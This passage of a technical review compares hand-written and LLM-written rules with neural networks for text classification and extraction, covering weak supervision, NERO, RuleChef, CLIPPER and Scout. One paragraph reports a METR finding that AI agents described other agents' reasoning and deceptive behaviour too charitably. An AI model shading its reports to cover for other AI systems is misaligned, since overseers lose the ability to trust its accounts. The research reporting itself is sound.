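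Any regex is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine that reads one word at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. This regex needs three states. The automaton starts in state 0, enters state 1 when it reads "how", and moves from there to state 2 if the next word is "far" or "long". The word "distance" takes it directly from state 0 to state 2. In states 0 and 2, it can also stay put on any word. The query matches if the automaton can be in state 2 after the last word.

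The next step is to write these moves as numbers. Each word gets a matrix *T*, in which the entry in row *i* and column *j* is 1 if the word can take the automaton from state *i* to state *j*, and 0 if not. For "how", the rows are

(1, 1, 0), (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1).

A vector *h* records how many ways there are to reach each state. It starts as (1, 0, 0), and each word updates it by matrix multiplication:

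*h*(new) = *h*(old) × *T*(word).

For "tell me how far is Oakland airport", *h* stays at (1, 0, 0) through "tell me". It becomes (1, 1, 0) after "how" and (1, 0, 1) after "far", and stays there. The last number is 1, so the query matches. In "how is the weather", there is no transition out of state 1 on "is", so *h* returns to (1, 0, 0) and the query doesn't match.

The automaton reads a sentence word by word and updates a vector at each step, which makes it a recurrent network whose weights are all 0 or 1. Ordinary training can change these weights. For example, if the training data contain distance queries with the word "miles", training might give "miles" a weight of 0.7 for the move from state 0 to state 2. Such a query would then count as a partial match, although no regex mentions the word.

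The ATIS regexes need 107 states, so one matrix per word would require 11.4 million entries for a vocabulary of 1,000 words. Jiang and colleagues replace the matrices with a compressed version that is nearly equivalent and leaves only 56,100 numbers to train. They also mix in ordinary word vectors, so that training on one word can affect similar words. A final layer combines the separate regexes' results with graded versions of logical operations. For example, "A or B" becomes min(1, *a* + *b*), where *a* and *b* are the two match scores.

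They tested the method on ATIS, the TREC questions and a set of spam and non-spam messages. The original regexes had accuracies of 87.0%, 64.4% and 93.2%. The ordinary network in the comparison is a BiGRU, which is similar to a BiLSTM.

| Accuracy by share of training labels used | None | 1% | 10% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATIS, network built from regexes | 86.5% | 90.4% | 90.8% | 96.5% |
| ATIS, ordinary network | – | 70.7% | 88.4% | 96.8% |
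| TREC, network built from regexes | 62.0% | 67.8% | 79.6% | 91.3% |
| TREC, ordinary network | – | 62.7% | 80.1% | 91.5% |
| Spam, network built from regexes | 93.0% | 93.1% | 96.8% | 98.8% |
| Spam, ordinary network | – | 89.6% | 96.0% | 98.4% |

On all three datasets, the ordinary network overtakes the original regexes between 1% of the labels (40 to 50 sentences) and 10% (about 400 to 500). With 1% of the ATIS labels, the network has probably learned little more than to answer "flight" every time. With 10%, it leads the regexes by only 1.4 points on ATIS but by almost 16 on TREC, where the regexes were weak.

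Where the crossover falls thus depends on the quality of the rules as well as the task. Jiang and colleagues' 27 regexes for ATIS were right 18 percentage points more often than Luo and colleagues' 54. Part of that difference may come from what each system does when no regex matches, since a default answer of "flight" would usually be right.

The number of labels at the crossover is also higher than the table shows, because the researchers chose the networks' settings in the 10% runs using the full development sets, which contain 500 to 996 more labelled sentences. However, these networks lack the broad pretraining of BERT and its successors, which would probably have overtaken the regexes with fewer labels.

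Building a network from regular expressions helps most when labelled data is scarce. With all the labels, such a network does about as well as an ordinary one. Jiang, Jin and Tu (2021) report the same pattern for slot filling in *Neuralizing Regular Expressions for Slot Filling*. Li, Liu and colleagues (2021) also use automata in *Integrating Regular Expressions with Neural Networks via DFA*, but they give a different reason for the approach, that companies cannot keep thousands of hand-written rules in order.

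### Turning the trained network back into regexes

The trained network still has states and moves, so Jiang and colleagues can convert it back into an automaton, and therefore into a set of regexes. To do so, they recompute the matrices, set every weight above a threshold to 1 and the others to 0, and round the final layer in a similar way. They seem likely to have converted the networks trained on all the labels, and the table is based on that assumption.

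| Dataset | Original regexes | Trained network | Regexes recovered from the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATIS | 87.0% | 96.5% | 87.5% |
| TREC | 64.4% | 91.3% | 73.6% |
| Spam | 93.2% | 98.8% | 92.0% |

Converting the trained network back into regexes loses most of the accuracy that training added. The recovered regexes keep about a third of the gain on TREC and a twentieth on ATIS, and on spam they are less accurate than the hand-written ones. This is direct evidence of a trade-off, because the network and the regexes have the same states and differ only in whether the weights can take values between 0 and 1. In the network, two weak clues with weights of 0.4 can add up to a fairly strong match, but a threshold of 0.5 rounds both weights down to 0.

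The recovered regexes are also harder to read. In the one for queries about aircraft, training added the sensible terms "jet" and "737", but the regex also contains a move that any of 787 different words can trigger, too many to check at a glance.

### Training a network on the output of rules

Weak supervision keeps the rules and the network separate. People write rules, a program uses them to label a large collection of text, and a network learns from those labels. *Snorkel*, the best-known system of this kind, calls the rules labelling functions. *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* (2026) gives the example of a function for reviews that returns "positive" if the text contains "excellent" and "negative" if it contains "terrible", and otherwise abstains.

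Rules often disagree, so the program has to combine their votes. The simplest method is a majority vote. A more ambitious one estimates how accurate each rule is and gives better rules more weight, and it can do this without any correct labels. Suppose that three rules vote on every review, that each is right more often than not, and that their errors are independent. If rules 1 and 2 are right with probabilities *a*₁ and *a*₂, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, and it follows that

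2 × (rate of agreement) − 1 = (2*a*₁ − 1)(2*a*₂ − 1).

If rules 1 and 2 agree on 74% of the reviews, rules 1 and 3 on 66%, and rules 2 and 3 on 62%, the left-hand sides are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (2*a*₁ − 1)² = 0.64, so *a*₁ is 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.8 and 0.7 for the other two rules.

If rule 1 now votes "positive" and the other two vote "negative", and both labels are equally common, the odds of positive to negative are 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 to 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.054 to 0.056. The review has a 51% probability of being negative. A majority vote would also make it negative, but would hide that the evidence is almost evenly balanced. If the network learns from the probability itself, it can give such doubtful cases little weight. In practice, rules abstain and make related mistakes, which complicates the estimate.

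The network can find more than the rules because it learns from whole texts. A review containing "excellent" may also mention fast delivery, and the network can learn from this to recognise satisfied customers who never write "excellent". *Snorkel* (2017) concludes that its training sets approach the quality of large hand-labelled ones.

In weak supervision, rules label the training data, but people end up using the network trained on it. The rules explain how the data got their labels, and editing a rule changes the network only after retraining. Deleting the rule for "excellent" will not remove any particular answer. Weak supervision therefore uses readable knowledge to build an opaque model, and the network's accuracy doesn't count as accuracy for rules.

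### NERO on TACRED

*NERO* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2019) shows how much accuracy this adds. A program collected phrases that often occur between two entities, and people assigned relations to the useful ones, which produced 270 rules for TACRED. These rules exactly matched only 1,630 of about 75,000 training sentences. For each of the rest, a soft matcher found the closest rule and assigned that rule's relation, weighted by similarity. An LSTM then learned from both groups of sentences.

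| System on TACRED | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270 rules, exact matching | 85.0% | 11.4% | 20.1% |
| LSTM trained on the exactly matched sentences | 38.1% | 39.6% | 38.8% |
| NERO's network | 54.0% | 48.9% | 51.3% |
| NERO, answering with the closest rule | 45.6% | 45.2% | 45.3% |

The network's F1 is 31 points higher than that of the rules used to train it, but its precision is 31 points lower. Using the soft matcher's predictions directly at least lets a user see which rule was closest, but it lowers F1 by 6 points.

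Zhou and colleagues also compared the human effort needed to label rules and to label sentences. An LSTM needed about 3,000 labelled sentences to match NERO with 270 rules. Five computer science students spent about 18 seconds on each rule and 21 seconds on each sentence. Forty minutes of labelling rules produced a network as good as one trained on 1,000 labelled sentences, which would take over five hours to produce. Rules save time because one rule can label many sentences.

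A pretrained network would now need fewer labels than the LSTM in that comparison. In Christou and Tsoumakas's test, GPT-5.4, given no rules or labels, did slightly better on TACRED than NERO's network, so rules are no longer the only option when there are few or no labels.

### The clean-label objection

Weak supervision usually needs some correct labels. A network trained for too long on the rules' labels starts to reproduce the rules' mistakes, so researchers stop training when its score on a set of hand-labelled ("clean") examples no longer improves. They often use the same examples to choose other settings. In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) asked what would happen if researchers trained the network on the clean examples instead.

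One study tested five weak supervision methods on eight English datasets, always with the pretrained network RoBERTa. Without clean examples, the methods did little or no better than the rules' own labels. With the full clean sets, all five beat the rules, but a network trained directly on those sets beat the methods in almost every case.

In text classification, training on ten cleanly labelled examples per class was usually enough to match COSINE, one of the best weak supervision methods. Relation classification took 10 to 20 examples per class, and named entity recognition took 50 sentences on one dataset and 400 on another. Weak supervision had a clear advantage only when there were fewer than about five clean examples per class.

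NERO is open to the same objection. Zhou and colleagues describe it as learning without labelled sentences, but they set the threshold for answering "no relation" using TACRED's development set, which has 25,763 labelled sentences in their version.

One compromise is to train on the rules' labels first and on the clean labels afterwards. Zhu and colleagues found that this helps when clean labels are very scarce. With 50 clean examples per class (or 500 sentences for named entities), it added less than one point on six of the eight datasets. Clean examples that contradicted the rules were the most useful, and results fell substantially when more than 70% of the clean examples agreed with the rules. This makes sense because a network that has already learned the rules gains little from examples that agree with them.

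### Harder tasks and better rules

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, replied that the older datasets are too easy. They repeated the comparison on six of them and confirmed that, on four, training on clean labels alone caught up with fewer than 200 labels. They then tested tasks with more classes or more specialised content. On two of these, bank customers' queries with 77 intents and Amazon reviews from 31 product categories, catching up took more than 1,000 labels.

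These results conflict less than the titles suggest. With 77 intents, 1,000 labels is only about 13 per intent, close to the 10 per class in the earlier study. Having more classes raises the total cost of labelling, but that does not show that each class is harder to learn. The product categories, at more than 32 labels each, are somewhat stronger evidence of greater difficulty per class.

The third case, on unfair clauses in online terms of service, is stronger still. Over 90% of the sentences belong to one class, and a law student wrote the rules. With all 200 clean labels, the network that also learned from the rules had a macro-F1 of 58.2%, compared with 34.7% for the one that did not. (The paper's text gives the gap as 5 points, which does not match its table.) A random sample of 200 sentences would include fewer than 20 with an unfair clause of any kind, but a lawyer can write a rule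 for a clause without waiting for examples.

Better rules also move the crossover. On ChemProt, a set of statements about how chemicals affect proteins, Zhang and colleagues revised an existing set of rules with advice from a doctoral student in neuroscience. Coverage fell from 86% to 81%, but precision rose from 55% to 63%, and the crossover, measured by F1, moved from about 800 labels to 1,600. With the revised rules, the accuracies were:

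| Clean labels | Network trained on clean labels only | Network trained on rules' labels, then clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50.4% | 62.5% |
| 200 | 58.5% | 68.5% |
| 401 | 68.4% | 72.6% |
| 803 | 77.3% | 77.8% |
| 1,607 | 81.6% | 82.0% |

Both columns describe an opaque network. The rules by themselves label 81% of the texts and are right on 63% of those, so they get about 51% of all texts right. The network trained only on clean labels passes that figure just after 100 labels, or about 10 for each of the ten classes. So the rules remain useful as teachers until about 1,600 labels, but as a readable replacement for the network they fall behind at around 100. (People who planned to use the rules directly might have written them differently, perhaps with a default label for the remaining 19% of the texts.)

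Zhang and colleagues also tested several ways of combining the rules' votes. A simple majority vote was among the best. FlyingSquid, which estimates the rules' accuracy from triples of rules, much as in the example above, was usually the worst.

### Languages with little labelled data

Zhu and colleagues limit their objection to English, for which strong pretrained networks exist. In one experiment, they replaced the standard RoBERTa, pretrained on about 100 billion words, with a version pretrained on only one million, and the network did little or no better than the rules it was learning from. Rules might therefore remain competitive for longer in languages with little text of any kind.

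The rules can sometimes come from another language. Zhang and colleagues had English rules for classifying requests to a voice assistant. They machine-translated Chinese and Japanese requests into English, applied the rules and trained a network in the original language on the resulting labels. A network trained without these labels needed more than 1,000 clean labels to perform as well. For Norwegian, where they simulated having only a fifth of the requests, it needed more than 1,500. However, many languages have neither the good machine translation nor the pretrained networks that these three have.

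Zarma, a language of Niger, is a more realistic case. In *R2T* (2025), a native speaker and a researcher took about four hours to write rules that tag Zarma words with their parts of speech. Tagging is a different task from information extraction, but extraction rules often depend on such tags. The rules alone tagged 62.4% of the words correctly, with a macro-F1 of 58.4%. They scored perfectly on three of the eight tags and zero on two others.

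A BiLSTM trained to follow the same rules, with no labelled training sentences, reached a macro-F1 of 96.8%. AfriBERTa, a network pretrained on African languages, reached 94.1% after training on 300 labelled sentences. The rules were therefore more useful than 300 labelled sentences for training, but on their own they tagged much less accurately than either network. The rules also relied on some labelled data, because their developers refined them on 100 development sentences.

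A transformer trained on the Zarma rules scored only 85.2%, possibly because it was too large for the 25,000 sentences available. The newest kind of network is therefore not necessarily the best choice for a small language. Transformers are a better choice where there is enough text to pretrain them. According to *HomoEnsNER* (2026), pretrained transformers are now the basis of named entity recognition for Indian languages, and networks pretrained on a single language often beat multilingual ones.

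### Rules without a parser

The founder rule needs an entity tagger and a parser. English has good ones, but many languages have no reliable parser, so nobody can use a rule of that form for them, even if it is easy to write. The shortage of labelled data that makes rules attractive also makes it hard to build the tools they need.

In agglutinative languages, which build words by adding a series of suffixes to a stem, the suffixes can partly substitute for a parser. In Manipuri, a language of north-eastern India, "-na" marks the one who acts, "-bu" the one acted on and "-da" a location, as in "Imphal-da". A rule for finding founders in Manipuri text could look for a person with "-na" and an organisation with "-bu" near a verb of founding. Word order, which is fairly free in Manipuri, would not matter. The rule would need a list of suffixes and an entity tagger but no parser. It would not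 be perfectly reliable, because a suffix can mean different things in different contexts.

Jimmy and Arun built a system on this idea in *Neuro-Symbolic Relation Extraction in Agglutinative Languages*. The system splits each word into a stem and suffixes and links these to the entities in a graph. A neural network turns the graph into vectors. A Tsetlin machine, which learns rules made of yes-or-no conditions, then chooses among 12 relations. One of its rules assigns the relation "affects" if the first entity is an event, the second is a group and certain other combinations are absent.

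Jimmy and Arun report an accuracy of 91.7%. XLM-R, a multilingual pretrained network, had an F1 of zero on ten of the 12 relations. Taken at face value, this would be the clearest victory for rules over networks in any of these experiments, but there are several reasons to doubt it:

- The test contains only 495 pairs of entities that do have a relation, so the system never has to recognise that there is none, which is the hardest part of TACRED. The paper does not say which of these pairs it kept out of training, and a machine with 2,000 to 5,000 rules could easily memorise 495 cases.
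- Suffixes played almost no part. The system's suffix conditions applied to only 16 of the 495 pairs, and entity types did most of the work. Those types came from human annotation, so a real entity tagger would lower the score.
- The networks seem to have failed to train properly. A program that always gave the most common relation would be right on 32% of the pairs, while the system's own network with an ordinary final layer was right on 27%.

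The rules are also only partly readable. Some include conditions such as "EMB_POS_8", which refers to a number in the network's vector that a person cannot interpret. Jimmy and Arun did not compare the system with a large language model, which could attempt the task from a description of the relations. Testing a version with only the suffix and entity-type conditions on new sentences that include unrelated pairs would show much more about what readable rules can do for Manipuri.

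## Experiments in which a language model writes the rules

The programs that wrote rules in the few-shot experiments had only small neural networks to guide them and produced many rules that no competent person would have written. A current language model captures word meanings much better and can write working code, so it should write better rules. Researchers tested this in 2026 with two systems, RuleChef and CLIPPER.

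In both systems, the language model reads labelled examples and writes regexes or short Python functions, which then run without it. Unlike in weak supervision, where rules train the network that people use, people here use the rules themselves. They can therefore trace each answer to a rule, and the same text always gets the same answer. Running the rules also takes very little compute. RuleChef's rules process a passage from a court case in 0.6 milliseconds, compared with about 1.5 seconds for a language model prompted to do the same task.

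Another possible reason to have a language model write rules instead of giving the answers is that a person can check the rules for bias. *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (Kumar, Cohen and Cohen, 2026), which introduced CLIPPER, cites an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into how AI agents behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. METR's staff worked with AI agents to write simple regexes that sort the messages. The agents could have sorted the messages directly, but METR found that they tended to describe other agents' reasoning and deceptive behaviour too charitably.

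### How RuleChef writes and revises rules

RuleChef learns rules in four steps:

1. The language model gets a description of the task and some labelled examples, and writes a first set of rules. If there are several classes, it writes the rules for one class at a time and also sees examples of the others. The prompt tells it to prefer precision to recall, and to describe the structure of the values instead of listing the ones it has seen.
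2. A program runs the rules on more labelled texts, scores each rule and collects the errors.
3. The model gets the rules, their scores and a sample of the errors, and proposes a patch, which can add, change or remove rules.
4. The program tests the patch on labelled texts that it has held out for this purpose, and keeps the patch only if it passes.

The last three steps repeat. Users can also switch on a "coordinator", a set of further calls to a language model for deciding which classes need the most work, criticising individual rules and proposing merges of overlapping rules.

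An ordinary program can supply hints for the first step. PyPI's *RuleChef* page, in the main public repository of Python software, gives an example with the dates 2024-01-15, 2024-02-28 and 2023-12-01. The program derives one pattern that lists the dates and another that describes their form:

`\d{4}\-\d{2}\-\d{2}`

This pattern matches four digits, a hyphen, two digits, another hyphen and two more digits. It covers dates that the examples lack, with the minor drawback that it also accepts invalid dates such as 2024-99-99. Generalizing from examples of dates to a rule is so mechanical that it hardly needs a language model.

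### Court cases: format and meaning

RuleChef's developers tested it on English-language cases from the European Court of Human Rights in which people had marked the personal information to hide for anonymisation. They divided the entity types into those that usually have a recognisable format (codes, dates and quantities) and those that depend more on meaning (people, organisations, places, demographic details and miscellaneous identifiers).

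On the format types, the rules had an F1 of about 79%, compared with about 75% for a language model prompted to do the task. On the meaning types, the prompted model had the highest F1, at 57%. The rules still beat GLiNER2, a network that looks for whatever entity types the user names, and they had the highest precision of all the systems. Repeated runs of RuleChef differ by about 3 points even on the format types, so its lead over the prompted model there may be partly due to chance.

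The developers also added the parts of the learning process one at a time:

| Learning process | F1, format types | F1, meaning types | Rules | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round of writing | 74.2% | 7.4% | 31 | 8 |
| With patches | 63.2% | 38.2% | 38 | 12 |
| With patches and held-out tests | 83.5% | 44.4% | 36 | 14 |
| The same, with three rounds of coordination | 80.9% | 35.9% | 21 | 19 |
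| The same, with eight rounds of coordination | 81.7% | 47.8% | 9 | 33 |

The model could write usable rules for dates and numbers almost at once, but its first rules for people and places were close to useless. Patches improved the rules for people and places but made the rules for dates and numbers worse, presumably because a change that fixed one error caused others. The held-out test prevented most of this decline.

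With eight rounds of coordination, nine rules did about as well as 36 had done before. The smaller set should be easier to read, but a single regex can contain a long list of alternatives, so nine regexes may take longer to read than expected.

Scores vary widely within both the format and meaning groups. In one run, the F1 for format types was 85.1% for dates, 45.4% for codes and only 5.7% for quantities, while people, a meaning type, scored 53.4%. The quantity rule also matched case numbers such as 1432/03, though human feedback later reduced this problem. A recognisable format therefore isn't enough if other things in the same documents look similar. The format group's high average probably comes mostly from dates, which are much more common than codes.

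Some of the learned rules show how format and meaning overlap. Their precision here comes from development texts, not the final test.

| What the rule matches | Precision | Matches |
|---|---|---|
| A day followed by a month | 95% | 362 |
| A title such as "Mr" or "Dr" before a capitalised word | 93% | 69 |
| A capitalised word after "lives in" or "resides in" | 100% | 12 |
| Items on a list of institutions, such as the BBC and the House of Lords | 47% | 30 |
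| Initials with full stops | 35% | 17 |

The rule for people looks for names with a title, a format that makes it nearly as precise as the rule for dates. But it misses anyone whose name appears without a title. The list of institutions matches too much, because it includes words as general as "Parliament".

On 127 complete cases, the 22 rules that RuleChef learned had a precision of 73.8% and a recall of 71.9% for the marked identifiers. A Longformer, a transformer for long documents, had a precision of 83.6% and a recall of 91.9% after training on 1,013 cases. RuleChef learned from 1,000 passages, which contain much less text, so the difference in training data may explain some of the gap.

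Recall matters most in this task, because one missed name can identify a person. Suppose a document contains 20 identifiers and a system misses each one independently. The system would hide all 20 in about 0.14% of documents at a recall of 71.9%, and in 18% at a recall of 91.9%. Real misses are not independent, since a system that misses a name once will often miss it again. RuleChef's developers describe the rules as superior to a ready-made RoBERTa network, whose precision was only 44.1%. But that network's recall was 90.6%, so it would surely be safer for anonymisation.

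### Banking queries: the rules rarely err but often give no answer

RuleChef's developers also tested it on five intents from BANKING77, a set of bank customers' queries. The system learned 126 rules. Of 200 queries, 125 matched a rule and 122 of those got the right intent, which gives a precision of 97.6% and a recall of 61.0%. The other 75 queries got no answer. A prompted language model classified 98% of the queries correctly, a network trained without labelled banking queries 96.5%, and a simple classifier on top of a network's sentence vectors 95%.

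RuleChef's *Benchmarks* page gives recall by intent for another run, in which 108 rules matched 60.5% of the queries:

| Intent | Recall |
|---|---|
| Exchange rate | 95% |
| Pending cash withdrawal | 82% |
| Card arrival | 62% |
| Limits on disposable cards | 40% |
| Beneficiary not allowed | 22% |

Most customers who ask about the exchange rate use those two words, so one short regex finds their questions. The last intent covers transfers the bank won't allow to a certain recipient. One of its rules requires "beneficiary" or "beneficiaries", followed later by "not allowed", "fail", "denied" or "can't". That rule would miss a customer who asks why their payments to their sister keep getting rejected. One label can thus have many more uncommon wordings than another in the same dataset.

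Only the first rules came from five examples per intent, although the page calls this a five-shot test. RuleChef then used about 660 more labelled queries to revise them. None of the 121 matches in that run was wrong, and the page concludes that rules never give wrong answers, but three matches were wrong in the run with 126 rules. The five intents are easy to tell apart. With all 77 intents, the exchange-rate regex would also match a complaint that the bank had charged the wrong rate on a card payment.

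### CLIPPER: one rule at a time

RuleChef has the language model write a whole set of rules and then revises the set. CLIPPER has it write one rule at a time and uses boosting, which gives more weight to the examples that the existing rules get wrong. Its procedure comes from SLIPPER, a rule learner that William Cohen, one of CLIPPER's developers, created with Yoram Singer in 1999. SLIPPER builds each rule by adding and removing simple conditions, such as whether a message contains a certain word. In CLIPPER, the language model writes the rule instead.

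Each example *i* has a label *y*ᵢ, which is +1 for the class that the rules should find and −1 otherwise, and a weight *D*ᵢ. The weights add up to 1. For a proposed rule, let *p* be the total weight of the positive examples that it matches and *q* the total weight of the negative ones. The rule's vote is

α = ½ ln( (*p* + ε) / (*q* + ε) ),

where ε is 1 divided by twice the number of examples and prevents division by zero. If the program accepts the rule, it multiplies the weight of every matching example by exp(−*y*ᵢα) and rescales all the weights to add up to 1. The final classifier computes

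*F*(*x*) = *b* + the sum of α over the rules that match *x*

and answers "positive" if *F*(*x*) is above zero. The constant *b* is a default vote, usually against the rarer class.

Suppose there are 1,000 messages, each with a starting weight of 0.001, and 200 of them are spam. The program sets the default first. Spam has a total weight of 0.2 and the rest 0.8, so *b* = ½ ln(0.2/0.8) = −0.693 (leaving out ε, which makes little difference here). Reweighting by this vote gives each class half the total weight, or 0.0025 per spam message and 0.000625 per other message.

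One round then works as follows:

1. The program draws 100 messages at random, with heavier messages more likely to appear, and shows them to the language model with their labels.
2. The model writes a rule, for example a regex that requires "claim" followed by "prize".
3. The program runs the rule on all 1,000 messages. Suppose that it matches 120 spam messages and 30 others. Then *p* = 120 × 0.0025 = 0.3 and *q* = 30 × 0.000625 = 0.01875.
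4. The program checks whether √*p* − √*q*, here 0.41, is better than the same measure for a rule that matches everything, here 0. It is, so the program keeps the rule with α = ½ ln 16 = 1.386. (If it had failed, the program would have discarded the rule and adjusted *b*.)
5. The program divides the weights of the 120 correct matches by 4 and multiplies those of the 30 wrong ones by 4.

After rescaling, the 80 missed spam messages have 24% of the weight, up from 20%, and the 30 wrong matches have 9%, up from 2%. The next sample will contain more of both and fewer of the messages that the rule classifies correctly. A message that matches only this rule gets a score of −0.693 + 1.386 = 0.693 and counts as spam, while a message that matches no rule gets −0.693 and does not count as spam.

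A person can trace each answer by listing the matching rules and adding up their votes. But each vote depends on the earlier rules, because the program calculated it after those rules had changed the weights. Deleting a rule can therefore change the result for a message that still matches another rule, which makes CLIPPER's rules somewhat harder to edit than a plain list.

### CLIPPER on short texts

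Kumar and colleagues tested CLIPPER on two spam datasets and three sets of review sentences, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap language model, as the rule writer. They compared it with SLIPPER and with HS-Tree, a decision-tree learner that was the best of their other readable methods. With 750 training texts, the shares of wrong answers were:

| Dataset | CLIPPER | SLIPPER | HS-Tree |
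|---|---|---|---|
| SMS spam | 2.0% | 3.7% | 6.1% |
| YouTube spam | 8.3% | 34.0% | 6.6% |
| Amazon reviews | 19.2% | 29.0% | 29.1% |
| Yelp reviews | 19.6% | 28.8% | 27.4% |
| IMDb reviews | 24.8% | 34.7% | 37.2% |
| Average | 14.8% | 26.0% | 21.3% |

SLIPPER seems to have malfunctioned on the YouTube dataset, because its error rose from 22.5% with 200 comments to 34.0% with 750. Without that dataset, CLIPPER's average lead over SLIPPER falls from about 11 points to just under 8, which is still large.

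These five tests include no neural network, so they show how far rule learning has improved but not how much accuracy is lost by using rules instead of a network. The remaining errors suggest that the loss on reviews could be considerable. CLIPPER classified 75% of the IMDb sentences correctly, while the LSTM that Sushil and colleagues turned into rules in 2020 classified 84% of the film review sentences in SST-2 correctly. This comparison is only weak evidence, because the LSTM learned from far more sentences and the test was different. Trying a modern pretrained network on the same 750 sentences would be an inexpensive way to measure the loss properly.

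### CLIPPER and RuleChef on the same banking queries

The five banking intents allow a rough comparison with networks. Kumar and colleagues ran CLIPPER and RuleChef on them with the same language model and the same training queries. CLIPPER learned up to six rules for each intent and chose the intent with the highest score. In one version, the language model could also use a tool to test a condition on all the training queries before submitting a rule.

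| Training queries | CLIPPER with the tool | CLIPPER without it | RuleChef |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14.6% wrong | 16.8% wrong | 53.7% wrong |
| 200 | 8.0% wrong | 11.0% wrong | 39.7% wrong |
| 600 | 8.4% wrong | 9.1% wrong | 34.9% wrong |

At its best, CLIPPER was right on 92% of the queries with at most 30 rules, 3 points below the 95% that the RuleChef paper reports for the classifier on sentence vectors and 6 points below prompting. The 92% and 95% figures come from different papers, which may have used different amounts of training data, and on 200 queries a gap of 3 points is only six queries. Still, this is the closest that readable rules come to a network on varied wording in these experiments, and a person could read all the rules in a few minutes.

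RuleChef did badly in this test mainly because its rules matched only about half the queries. Kumar and colleagues labelled each unmatched query with the most common intent in the training data, which is usually wrong when there are five intents. They found that after a few rounds of revision, RuleChef tended to replace its first rules with one broad regex per intent. Having fewer rules did little harm on the court cases, but here it probably made RuleChef miss many of the less common wordings.

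The choice of model may also have mattered, since RuleChef's developers used Kimi K2 and their rules left a smaller share of the queries unanswered. But their published result still amounts to an error rate of 39% if unanswered queries count as errors, nearly five times CLIPPER's. Some of that gap reflects different aims. RuleChef's developers wrote in its prompt that a missed match is better than a wrong one, while CLIPPER assigns an intent to every query. A bank that passes unmatched queries to its staff might well prefer RuleChef's behaviour.

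### Medical notes: 55 labels and ten values

Doctors use standard calculators to estimate things like kidney function from a patient's data. In a harder classification test, rules were used to identify which of 55 calculators a patient note required. Kumar and colleagues write that CLIPPER "does well" here, but its best accuracy was 28.5%, with 3,302 training notes. SLIPPER, which could test only for the presence of single words, reached 30.9% with the same notes. With 870 training notes, CLIPPER was more accurate, at 26.6% compared with 24.2% for SLIPPER.

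Both did far better than random guessing, which would be right less than 2% of the time. The notes came without the doctor's question, and a note with many measurements may suit several calculators, so even an expert might not score highly. Without a result for a neural network or a person, nobody can tell how much of the 71% error rate comes from the rules.

The same notes gave much better results when the task was to extract values. Here the program told the rules which calculator and which value it needed, such as the patient's age, weight or blood sodium. A rule returned a value or nothing, and if several rules matched, the value with the most votes won. The regex for age is typical:

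`(\d+(?:\.\d+)?)-year-old`

The rule for age captures the number in "an 89-year-old Japanese woman". For sex, one rule returns "Female" if the note contains "woman", "female" or "girl". It would mislabel a man whose note uses one of those words for a relative, unless other rules outvoted it.

| Source of the extraction rules | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regexes by CLIPPER | 96.3% | 86.0% | 90.8% |
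| Python functions by CLIPPER | 96.1% | 91.4% | 93.7% |
| Regexes by the researchers with Claude Fable 5.1 | 97.0% | 93.7% | 95.3% |

Python functions found more of the values than regexes did, partly because functions can calculate. For example, if a note gives a platelet count of "233 k/µL", the correct answer is 233,000. A regex can only copy the 233, but a function can multiply it by 1,000.

An F1 of 93.7% is far above what exact rules achieved on relations between entities. Doctors write ages and laboratory values in only a few ways, so these items resemble phone numbers, which a one-line pattern can find. The experiment again lacks a neural baseline. An automatic process also produced some of the labels, so some of the remaining errors may be in the labels.

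### Whether a stronger model writes better rules

The few-shot experiments left open whether rules would match language models on relation classification if an equally strong model wrote them. Neither RuleChef's tests nor CLIPPER's include that task. However, Kumar and colleagues ran CLIPPER with different language models on seven tabular datasets, such as census and credit data. With 250 training cases, its average error ranged from 23.3% with Claude Sonnet 5 to 24.8% with Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open-weight model. Gemini 3.5 Flash also scored 24.8%, slightly worse than the older and cheaper Flash-Lite.

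The learning procedure made more difference than the model. With 1,200 training cases, Flash-Lite's error was 24.8% when it wrote a complete classifier at once from a sample of 100 of those cases, and 22.4% when it wrote one rule at a time and saw a new sample of 100 for each rule. General coding agents, which could explore the data freely, did about as well as CLIPPER with a frontier model and several points worse with a small one. Several of the frontier agents cost between $0.39 and $1.02 per run, compared with $0.04 for CLIPPER.

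Results on tables may not carry over to text. Chance limits every model's accuracy on income or credit data, which leaves little room for a better rule writer to improve the results. In the extraction test, where the answers are clearer, the rules that people wrote with a frontier model were better, but by less than 2 points. Running CLIPPER with a frontier model on Few-Shot TACRED would be a more direct test.

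### Scout: rules that find the passage

Some answers are in the document but not in any fixed wording. *Scout* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2027) gives an example from the annual reports that American companies file with the financial regulator. A regex can extract the file number. But searching for "material weakness" to detect a serious flaw in a company's financial controls can give a false alarm, because the phrase also appears in reports that disclose no such flaw.

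Scout therefore has one language model write Python rules that return only the part of the document that should contain the answer, and another read that part and answer the question. If the question is how much a company's sales grew, one rule might return the income statement, another the whole section on financial statements, and a third the text around "net sales".

Some of these rules return too much text and others miss the answer, so Scout selects a subset that works on a sample of documents and returns little text. At each step, it adds the rule that handles the most remaining documents per unit of extra text. For example, the rule for the income statement might work on eight of ten sample reports and return 2,000 words, while the rule for the whole section works on nine and returns 30,000. The first handles four reports per 1,000 words and the second only 0.3, so Scout takes the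 first and then looks for rules that handle the other two reports.

Lin and colleagues prove that finding the cheapest possible subset is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. They also prove that the cost of Scout's choice is at most the minimum times a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of sample documents. For 20 documents, the logarithm is about 3. The proof assumes that extra text never turns a right answer into a wrong one, which another study found to hold for over 94% of documents. This bound limits only the cost of the rules on the sample and does not guarantee accuracy on new documents.

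For new documents, Scout tries the selected rules in order, and a cheap language model checks whether the text they return is sufficient. If it never is, Scout falls back on the full set of rules. The averages over six collections of 100 to 294 documents were:

| Method | Accuracy | Cost per document |
|---|---|---|
| A language model agent reads every document in full | 89.5% | $0.32 |
| An agent writes and selects the rules without Scout | 73.9% | $0.016 |
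| Scout | 89.8% | $0.0047 |

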